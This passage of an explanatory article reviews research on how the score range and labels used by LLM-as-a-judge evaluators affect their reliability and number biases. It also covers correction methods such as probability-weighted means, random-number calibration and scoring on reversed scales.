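| Human-LLM ICC | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truth of short answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
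| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

MT-Bench does best on 0 to 10 and STS-B on 0 to 100. Mistral and Gemini also do best on 0 to 100, though Gemini's margin is 0.002. These results are too imprecise for picking a range for each benchmark, because with 25 items the interval around MT-Bench's 0.517 runs from about 0.2 to 0.75.

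#### Range, granularity and the dip at 0 to 10

The students could use fractions on every range, so someone who wanted to give 74% could write 3.7, 7.4 or 74. The study therefore varies the range but not the granularity, so it can't show whether a judge should have six scores or 101. The LLM judges may have used fewer distinct scores on the shorter ranges, because only the prompts for MT-Bench and SummEval mention decimals. A model that has to reply with "a single number" from 0 to 5 may well stick to whole numbers.

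Agreement was lowest on 0 to 10 and nearly the same on 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, whereas an effect of width itself would be expected to put 0 to 10 between the other two. The dip on 0 to 10 was among the students, mainly the men. The reliability of the men's average was 0.904 on 0 to 5, 0.836 on 0 to 10 and 0.898 on 0 to 100, while the women's figures were 0.933, 0.932 and 0.920. The LLM judges don't seem to be the cause, since their average was slightly more reliable on 0 to 10 than on either of the other ranges.

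Agreement between the men and the LLM judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751 between the first two ranges, compared with a fall from 0.831 to 0.805 for the women. Extra noise in the men's scores explains only part of this. Noise lowers a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability, so on its own it would have given

$$0.839 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.836}{0.904}} = 0.81$$

The rest of the drop suggests that the men's average scores also shifted relative to the judges' scores. With only six men, one or two who used the 0-to-10 range differently from the others could probably produce the whole effect. The poor result for 0 to 10 may therefore reflect this particular panel, so it is weak evidence against using that range with an LLM judge.

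The task and the judge matter far more than the range. On 0 to 5, the ICC varies from 0.517 to 0.905 across benchmarks and from 0.596 to 0.816 across judges. The researchers also looked at the items with the largest disagreements and found that, on all three ranges, the score usually depended on a single detail. In one case, an answer attributed a quotation to the novelist Michael Cunningham. The students gave it 3.07 out of 5 on average and the LLM judges gave it 0, a disagreement that a different range would not fix.

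Pooling the benchmarks also makes the judges look more consistent than they are. The LLM average has a reliability of 0.944 on the 0-to-5 range overall, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. On both benchmarks, the six judges agreed with one another less on 0 to 5 than on either wider range, even though 0 to 5 best matched people's ratings of summaries.

### Giving the same number again

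In a pilot study for a safety benchmark, LLM judges appeared to become much less consistent as scales got longer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing someone's political beliefs into a reply about their health. An LLM judge scores how severe the misuse is, and the benchmark counts a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a failure. To choose the scale, the researchers had three judges, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast, score 30 samples using rubrics of five to ten points.

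The third column of the table shows the agreement expected if the judges were equally accurate on every scale. It comes from the calculation below, not from the pilot.

| Points | All three judges gave the same score | Expected from finer steps alone | Normalised spread of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 40% (fitted) | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 32% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 26% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 21% | 0.113 |
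| 9 | 6.7% | 17% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 14% | 0.088 |

Exact agreement fell by 27 percentage points between five and ten points. Pure chance accounts for little of that. Three judges who pick scores at random, using each equally often, all match 1 time in 25 on a five-point scale and 1 time in 100 on a ten-point scale, a difference of three percentage points. (Uneven use of the scores would raise both figures.)

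Most of the fall in agreement comes from the size of the steps. Suppose that the judges' impressions of a reply scatter by the same amount on every scale, and that each judge reports the nearest score. Let $R$ be the distance between the highest and lowest impressions, measured in steps of the scale. If the impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the boundaries between scores, all three judges report the same score with probability $1-R$ when $R$ is less than 1, and never otherwise. Expected agreement is therefore the average of $\max(0,\,1-R)$.

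For normally distributed errors, this average is 40% when the standard deviation is 0.37 of a step. Doubling the number of scores on the same span halves the length of each step, so the same errors have a standard deviation of 0.74 of a step, and agreement drops to 14%. The pilot found 13%. The results for eight and nine points are each about three samples lower than expected, which is within the noise for a test of this size.

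The pilot therefore provides no good evidence that the judges got worse on longer scales. If they didn't, the normalised spread should stay constant. It rose by a fifth between five and ten points, but it fluctuated so much in between that the increase could also be noise. Pulipaka and colleagues chose five points, which is sensible for anyone who needs judges to give identical scores. They could also have collected ten-point scores and merged them in pairs, which should restore most of the lost agreement while keeping the finer scores for other uses.

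The pilot compared the judges only with one another, so it can't show which scale gives the most accurate scores. The later comparison with human scores used only the five-point scale. The chosen judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched the human score exactly in 54% of cases and was within one point in 88% of cases for one type of failure and 84% for the other. This benchmark depends on which side of the cut-off a reply falls, and the judge and human agreed on that in 79% and 78% of cases for the two types of failure. Nobody has checked whether a longer scale would do better.

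A judge can also score the same item differently when the range changes. Li and colleagues had each of their LLM judges score all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks on each of the three ranges, then converted the scores to a common scale. The average ICC across the ranges was 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.949 on ToxiGen, but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was only 0.479. Because the judges ran at a temperature of 1, their scores would have varied somewhat even on an unchanged range. The study did not rerun the judges on the same range, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from changing the range.

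### Which ranges make a judge unstable

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen score ranges, including some unusual ones. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, open-ended requests and instruction following, then graded its own answers on each range. The prompt asked for a single number within the range and did not describe what any score meant.

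The researchers converted every score to a common scale of 0 to 100 and counted how many differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 range. This is a reasonable threshold. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 convert to 0, 20, 40 and so on, so rounding alone can move a score by at most 10. Pooling the six benchmarks gives these rates:

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
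| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10.2% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% |

Widening the range a hundredfold, from 0–10 to 0–1,000, had almost no effect. The remaining 10% or so might not be due to the range, because this study also did not run the same range twice. Of the ranges developers commonly use, 0–1 was the least stable.

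Ordinary ranges can still change the average score. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-5-mini gave itself an average of 97.4 out of 100 when grading from 0 to 5, but 93.3 when grading from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Across all six benchmarks, it gave 79% of the answers full marks on the 0-to-5 range. The averages on the wider ranges are probably lower because some answers that got 5 out of 5 got 9 out of 10, which converts to 90. The rates in the table don't count changes of exactly 10 points, but a drop from 100 to 90 makes an answer fail a threshold of 95.

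#### Where the limits fall

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the width of a range separately from the position of its limits, this time using 0 to 100 as the reference. They first kept the lower limit at 0.74 and raised the upper one. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 16.0% with an upper limit of 1.48, 9.8% with 4.74 and 9.6% with 15.74. Scores were therefore least stable on the narrowest range, but raising the upper limit from 4.74 to 15.74 made little difference.

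Moving the limits while keeping the width at 1 had a much larger effect:

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Most common score | Converted to 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 15.9% | 4.0 | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 90 |
| 6 to 7 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 80 |

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers, although it could have given 7.2. It seems to have used 7.0 for answers that would have earned full marks on another range, and the conversion turns each of these into

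$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80$$

(The figure of 59.2% is less certain, because 4.6 converts to exactly 90. For an answer with full marks on the reference range, that is right on the 10-point threshold.)

The problem arises when a number the model often gives lies just below the maximum and the range is narrow enough for the gap to matter. An odd-looking upper limit alone isn't enough. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 had a rate of only 12.1%, even though the judge often answered 2.0, because 2.0 is so close to the top that it converts to 95.

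Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one helped much more on mathematics than on open-ended requests. On MATH-500, the share of scores from the 6.2-to-7.2 range that differed from the 0-to-5 scores by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because few answers to an open-ended request count as fully correct. Giving the judge a list of the permitted scores helped less, reducing the share to 25.4% on MATH-500 and 93.7% on Arena-Hard.

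Tasks that call for judgement were generally more sensitive to the range than tasks with a checkable answer. Over the twelve alternative ranges, an average of 19.9% of scores on judgement tasks moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer. However, Arena-Hard, a judgement task, was steadier than AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. With Korean instructions, the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 0.74-to-1.48 range rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

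Models differ greatly in how much their scores change with the range. Seventeen models graded answers to science and mathematics questions on both the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 ranges. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models' scores usually changed less, though Qwen3 8B's changed less than Qwen3 32B's. For a developer using a strong recent model, the choice of range matters less than these averages for GPT-5-mini suggest.

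Some judges with unstable scores still usually rated correct answers above incorrect ones. Gemma 3 4B changed 88% of its scores by more than 10 points, but it gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-5.4 did so 93.4% of the time.

### Putting outputs in order

Most of this instability may not matter if the aim is to rank systems. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade eight models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MATH-500, with six of the ranges. The 0.74-to-1.48 range lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points, but on each benchmark the models ranked in the same order with all six ranges.

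This was not a hard test, since the models' Arena-Hard scores on the 0 to 5 scale ran from 42.3 to 96.4 and the closest two were 2 points apart. It also required every model to be graded on the same scale. GPT-4o mini beat Gemma 3 12B by 71.3 to 69.3 on the 0 to 5 scale, and by 67.2 to 65.4 on the 0 to 10 scale. But anyone who graded GPT-4o mini on 0 to 10 and compared it with an older 0 to 5 result for Gemma would see 67.2 against 69.3 and wrongly rank Gemma higher.

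Ranking individual outputs is harder than ranking systems. A system's average combines hundreds of scores, so it can reveal small differences between systems even if each score is coarse. Each output has only one score, so outputs with equal scores stay tied.

Search engines have this problem, because they must put the most relevant documents first. The usual way to do this with a language model is listwise ranking, in which the model sees several documents together and sorts them. Earlier studies found that listwise ranking works better than scoring each document separately, but many of them allowed only two labels, relevant or not. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate scoring would work as well if the model had more labels to choose from.

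They took the top 100 results of a keyword search for each query in ten public datasets and had GPT-4o score each document on a scale with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 labels. They measured the resulting rankings with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are among the first ten and nearer the top, up to a maximum of 1.

| Labels | Average of the ten datasets | TREC-DL 2019 (web search) | SciFact (scientific claims) | Touché (arguments) |
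|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.574 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.387 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.359 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.373 |

With two labels, separate scoring was 0.058 behind listwise ranking on average. The gap was 0.017 with five labels and 0.014 with eleven. The main experiments used eleven labels, but most of the improvement came from increasing the number from two to five. The theory for human graders has much the same pattern.

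Touché is the exception, because its results got steadily worse as the number of labels grew. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general instructions about relevance didn't suit a task about finding good arguments.

Every label came with a description, so a longer scale also meant more detailed instructions. On the eleven-point scale, for example, a 1 meant that the document contained only a keyword or phrase from the query. Some of the improvement may come from these descriptions rather than from the extra labels. An earlier experiment by another group used a scale of 0 to 10 without descriptions and got worse results, though with a different model.

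The researchers then compared eleven-label scoring with listwise ranking on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all on SciFact, DBPedia or News, and it used about 3.4 times as many tokens. However, a lack of significance does not prove that the methods are equal. In a second test, on two private datasets of tax and accounting documents with 334 queries and relevance labels from experts, listwise ranking was significantly better in all but one comparison. The margin for whole documents was small with GPT-4o (0.645 against 0.619) and larger with Llama (0.626 against 0.564).

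One possible reason is that the models had seen the public datasets in training. A model that remembers which documents are relevant will do well with either method, which hides any difference between the methods. Tax documents may also resemble one another more closely than ordinary search results do, so seeing them side by side helps more. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Better rankings did not always come with better scores. When the models ranked and scored the documents in the same reply, the rankings were about as good as before. In 10 of the 40 combinations, the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents significantly better than scores given to each document separately, but in 15 or 17, depending on the measure, they did so significantly worse.

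### Why the studies recommend different scales

Suppose that one judge gives three replies 8, 7 and 5 out of 10, and another gives them 7, 6 and 4. The judges rank the replies in the same order but give none of them the same score. Merging the scores in pairs makes a five-point scale, on which 1 and 2 become 1, 3 and 4 become 2, and so on. The first judge's scores become 4, 4 and 3, and the second's become 4, 3 and 2. The judges now give the same score to one of the three replies, but the first judge's scores no longer distinguish between the best two.

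The extra scale points that Godfrey and colleagues needed to break ties thus also lowered exact agreement for Pulipaka and colleagues. Matching human scores is a separate problem, because changing the number of scale points doesn't correct for a judge's strictness. The second judge in the example is a point stricter than the first, so if human scores are close to the first judge's, the second judge's scores need to be raised by one point before anyone applies a human threshold to them.

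The Arena-Hard averages suggest that the size of that adjustment can change with the range, so a developer who switches from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale should compare the judge with human scores again. There is little evidence that using more than about seven labels helps with ordering outputs.

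## Number preferences in language models and how to correct them

When an LLM judge gives a summary 4 out of 5, it has usually also assigned some probability to 3 and 5. Most evaluation programs keep only the 4. The discarded probabilities can show which of two outputs with equal scores is better. They also show that models favor certain numbers regardless of what they are grading.

### From prompt to score

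A language model writes one token at a time, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a number. At the place where the score belongs, the judge computes a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. On a scale of 1 to 5, only five of these logits matter, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{z_n/T}}{\sum_{m=1}^{5} e^{z_m/T}}$$

Here $z_n$ is the logit for score $n$ and $T$ is the temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to read ratings from 0 to 5 directly from a model. In ordinary use, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely token if the temperature is zero.

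Suppose a judge reads two lease summaries and gives the five scores these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Summary B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 |

Taking the most likely score for each summary produces a tie, although a 5 is three times as probable for A as for B. Sampling one score for each summary puts A ahead 51% of the time, ties them 31%, and puts B ahead 18%. A yes-or-no verdict loses even more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves sampled verdicts out of its main comparisons because they contain many ties and discard most of the ranking information in the probabilities.

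Offering more scores doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of answers from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer is labeled. When they used GPT-4o's most likely score, 17% of the pairs tied on a scale of 1 to 9 and 20% tied on a scale of 1 to 99. For Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%, a small change for eleven times as many scores. In effect, the longer scale evidently had far fewer than 99 levels.

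### Bunching at round numbers

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade news summaries on a 100-point scale. Most of the 64,000 scores lay between 70 and 100, and the models almost never gave scores below 60. Multiples of ten were especially common, as were 75, 85 and 95.

These models are now several generations old. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference for multiples of five in somewhat newer models. A model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and its most common score was 65. The paper shows the distribution only as a graph, so the strength of the preference is hard to judge. GPT-5-mini tends to answer 7.0 on a range from 6.2 to 7.2, which suggests that newer models still favour some numbers.

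Comparing neighbouring scores can provide evidence of a number preference, because the quality of the news summaries doesn't explain why 90 is far more common than 92. A cluster of high scores isn't evidence by itself, since the summaries may have deserved them.

Bunching may also do less harm than it seems to. The range from 70 to 100 contains seven multiples of five, and a scale with seven well-placed scores loses little information. The loss becomes serious when most outputs get the same two or three scores, or when the model picks a favoured number over a nearby one that would have been more accurate.

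Some of the preference seems to come from alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after this training. The models overused particular numbers little or not at all before it and more afterwards, and they also became worse at evaluation.

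The preferences appear even when there is nothing to grade. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small open models for random numbers. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading, gave too much probability to the highest numbers. Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the range, while Qwen 2.5 and Mistral favoured 1. The pattern depended on the range and on whether the prompt also described a grading task.

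### Changing the labels but not the criteria

A judge's score shouldn't depend on whether the prompt lists a rubric's best level first or last, or whether it labels five levels 1 to 5 or E to A. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five judges on four benchmarks. They listed the levels in descending or random order, and they replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

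GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, depending on the benchmark and the alteration. Qwen3 8B changed between 28% and 46%, and Qwen3 32B changed 52% in one test with Roman numerals. Most changes were probably small. GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1 on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with its own rubric for each task.

These percentages overstate the effect of the labels, because the researchers didn't run the original prompt twice to see how many scores would have changed anyway. They set the temperature to zero, but models can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting.

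The altered prompts didn't always make the scores worse. On BiGGen Bench, random order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.595, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 0.509 to 0.483. Adding a model answer worth 5 points changed between 35% and 49% of scores, more than most other alterations, and gave some of the best agreement with people. A prompt that changes many scores may therefore be an improvement, but only a comparison with human scores can show whether it is.

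#### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made a more drastic change and also measured the judges' ordinary inconsistency. (This is a different team from the one that compared thirteen score ranges.) They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", and kept the criteria the same. They then converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction:

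$$\tilde{s}^r = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a five-point scale this is $6 - s^r$, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score in both directions.

Seven judges scored outputs from five benchmarks at a temperature of zero, writing out their reasoning before each score. Each judge also scored everything a second time on the normal scale. The researchers took the share of scores that stayed the same in this repeat run and subtracted the share that stayed the same after reversal. The difference is the extra disagreement that came with the reversal. Here are four of the judges on SummEval's news summaries:

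| Judge | Same score in a repeat run | Same score after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 each kept about 81% of their scores after reversal, but reversal affected Gemma much more. gpt-5.4 changes about 14% of its scores in a repeat run, so reversal added only about 4 percentage points. (The differences use unrounded figures.) Gemma changes about 2% in a repeat run and 19% after reversal. It ranks second of the seven judges on agreement after reversal, but sixth when the changes from a repeat run are subtracted.

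The difference was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02 in 30 of them. The 0.02 mark is a practical guide to what counts as noticeable, not a statistical test. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 25 of those 30 combinations. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger difference than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

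The subtraction assumes that a judge is about as consistent on the reversed scale as on the normal one. Kim and colleagues checked this for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The model repeated 90.2% of its scores on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but only 65.0% matched across the two directions. Using the average of the two repeat rates instead of the normal-scale rate lowers the difference from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so extra noise on the reversed scale explains little of the difference.

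Two different faults could cause these disagreements. The judge might be biased towards certain numbers. If a summary falls between a 4 and a 5, a bias towards 4 would produce a 4. On the reversed scale the same summary falls between a 2 and a 1, and a bias towards 1 would produce a 1, which converts to a 5. Or the judge might fail to apply the reversal and give an excellent summary a 5, which converts to a 1. Both faults lower the rate of exact agreement. The second would rarely matter in practice, because few developers make 1 the best score. The test may therefore exaggerate the errors in ordinary grading.

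For six of the seven judges, the difference on SummEval was largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary. The researchers suggest that numbers have less influence when the judge can check a criterion against a text. But gpt-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, and on BiGGen Bench safety was among the most affected categories even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

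Rankings of whole systems were more stable than individual scores. On SummEval, reversal lowered the Kendall correlation between rankings by at most 0.085 more than a repeat run did. (Kendall's correlation compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite order.) On BiGGen Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, though there were only four systems.

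### Using all the probabilities

The simplest correction is to replace the likeliest score with the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_n n\,p_n$$

For the lease summaries above, this gives

$$\bar{s}_A = 2(0.05) + 3(0.15) + 4(0.50) + 5(0.30) = 4.05$$

$$\bar{s}_B = 2(0.10) + 3(0.35) + 4(0.45) + 5(0.10) = 3.55$$

This removes the tie, and the judge has to run only once. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods across several judges, grading formats and types of question, and found that the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows how often each method picked the better answer on RewardBench, with half credit for ties, when four judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9.

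| Judge | Reasoning first: likeliest score | Reasoning first: mean | Score only: likeliest score | Score only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. A tie counts as 50% correct, so the expected gain is 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. The mean should therefore help most with ranking individual outputs and much less with comparing systems, whose averages rarely tie.

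Developers who need whole-number scores can round the mean. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o's rounded mean was right 86.5% of the time, nearly matching the unrounded mean's 86.7%. The model's most likely score was right only 81.7% of the time, less often than on the nine-point scale.

Grading by the mean score instead of the most likely score requires a new pass mark. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, a judge reads two short stories. The most likely score for each is 5 out of 5, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31. With a threshold of 4, both stories would pass if graded by the most likely score and fail if graded by the mean. A mean can reach 5 only when the model gives every other score zero probability.

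Averaging also leaves number preferences in place. If a model gives extra probability to 4 for every output, all the means move towards 4.

#### Why reasoning reduces the benefit

The table also shows that using the mean helped less when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring. Once it has written, for example, that a reply is accurate but leaves out one detail, it puts most of the probability on one score. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation of the score distribution was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.31 with it. The judge may still be uncertain, since it could have written a different explanation that led to a different score.

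For these judges, skipping the explanation and taking the mean of the score distribution was the most accurate way to score answers separately. This may not hold for current judges. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts asked for only a brief explanation, whereas many newer models have been trained to reason at length. On questions with a checkable answer, working through the problem first may improve accuracy far more than a wider distribution does.

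### Sampling several scores

A developer who can't see the probabilities can estimate the mean by running the judge several times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the scores. In the lease example, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.80 for either summary, and averaging ten scores reduces it to 0.80/√10, or 0.25. With ten samples for each summary, B would still come out ahead about 6% of the time, down from 18% with one sample each.

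Stureborg and colleagues used this method because OpenAI at the time hid the token probabilities of its best models. The table shows GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with human ratings of news summaries.

| Scale | One score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5 in steps of about a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Averaging raised the correlation on the five-point scale, where ties are most common, and lowered it on the other three. But the single scores were sampled at a temperature of 0 and the ten averaged scores at a temperature of 1, so the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of samples. The higher temperature may have added more noise than averaging ten samples could remove.

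Sampling also takes ten times as much compute. In this test, one score on the 1-to-10 scale did better than ten scores on the 1-to-5 scale, so a slightly finer scale may break ties with less compute. That result comes from one old model on one set of summaries, so it is weak evidence about current judges.

### Dividing out the preferences

Asato and colleagues tried to remove the number preferences themselves. They wrote 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the scoring range and kept the ten whose wording was most predictable to the model. They then averaged the probability the model gave each number across those ten requests. A model without preferences would give each number on a five-point scale a probability of 0.2.

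The correction adds a term to each score's logit. In terms of probabilities, it amounts to

$$\tilde{p}_n \propto p_n \left(\frac{u}{r_n}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $r_n$ is the probability of $n$ in the random-number test, $u$ is the equal share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Scores that the model favours lose probability and neglected ones gain it. The final score is the mean of the corrected distribution.

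Suppose the judge of the lease summaries, when asked for random numbers, gives a 4 half the time, a 3 a fifth of the time, and each other number a tenth of the time. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), the correction multiplies the probability of a 4 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, leaves the probability of a 3 unchanged, and doubles the rest. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, A's mean rises from 4.05 to 4.24 and B's falls from 3.55 to 3.41. The gap widens because 4 was the judge's habitual answer, so the other scores carry more information about the summaries.

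The researchers tested a basic version and one that put the grading instructions before the random-number request. They compared both with contextual calibration, an older method that measures number preferences by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A". The figures are average rank correlations with human scores for five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All the methods used probability-weighted means, so any gain is in addition to the effect of that correction.

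| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with grading instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The largest gain, on sentence similarity, comes mostly from one model. Llama's correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. The correction may therefore help most when a judge has a severe problem. On summaries, the correction also brought the scores closer to human ones, reducing the mean squared error from 2.15 to 1.02.

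When grading helpfulness, most of the models gave most replies a 3 out of 4, although humans most often gave a 4. These models showed little preference for 3 when choosing random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A judge can evidently overuse a score for reasons other than number preference, such as being unable to tell good replies from excellent ones.

The method requires token probabilities, a set of human scores for choosing the correction strength $\lambda$, and new measurements for each model, task and range. The random-number prompts take little computation because they run once for the whole evaluation. Choosing $\lambda$ takes more care. When the researchers allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best values for the tuning examples didn't suit the test examples.

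*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) uses a second model from the same family to cancel the number preferences that both models share.

### Scoring in both directions

The reversed scale can also correct for number preferences. The judge scores each output once on each scale, and the program averages the normal score with the converted one. If the judge gives a 4 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, the 1 converts to a 5 and the result is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. This doubles the number of judge calls, but it doesn't require token probabilities and works with judges that reason before scoring.

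Averaging the two directions, rather than using a single normal run, raised the item-level correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040. On three benchmarks that test whether the judge picks the better answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, by at most 3.3 percentage points. Nine of those increases had confidence intervals entirely above zero.

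Any second run might have brought a similar gain, because averaging two runs reduces noise and breaks ties. Kim and colleagues checked this with four open judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing the directions was clearly better than two normal runs in 4 of the 20 judge-benchmark combinations and clearly worse in 2. It was never clearly better or worse than two reversed runs. With Gemma on RewardBench, for example, the mixture beat two normal runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so almost all of the gain there seems to have come from the reversed scale itself.

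The evidence that using both directions improves accuracy is therefore weak. The errors would cancel completely only if they were equal and opposite, and no result in the study shows that they are. Using both directions does make the final score depend less on an arbitrary choice of direction.

### When a provider hides the probabilities

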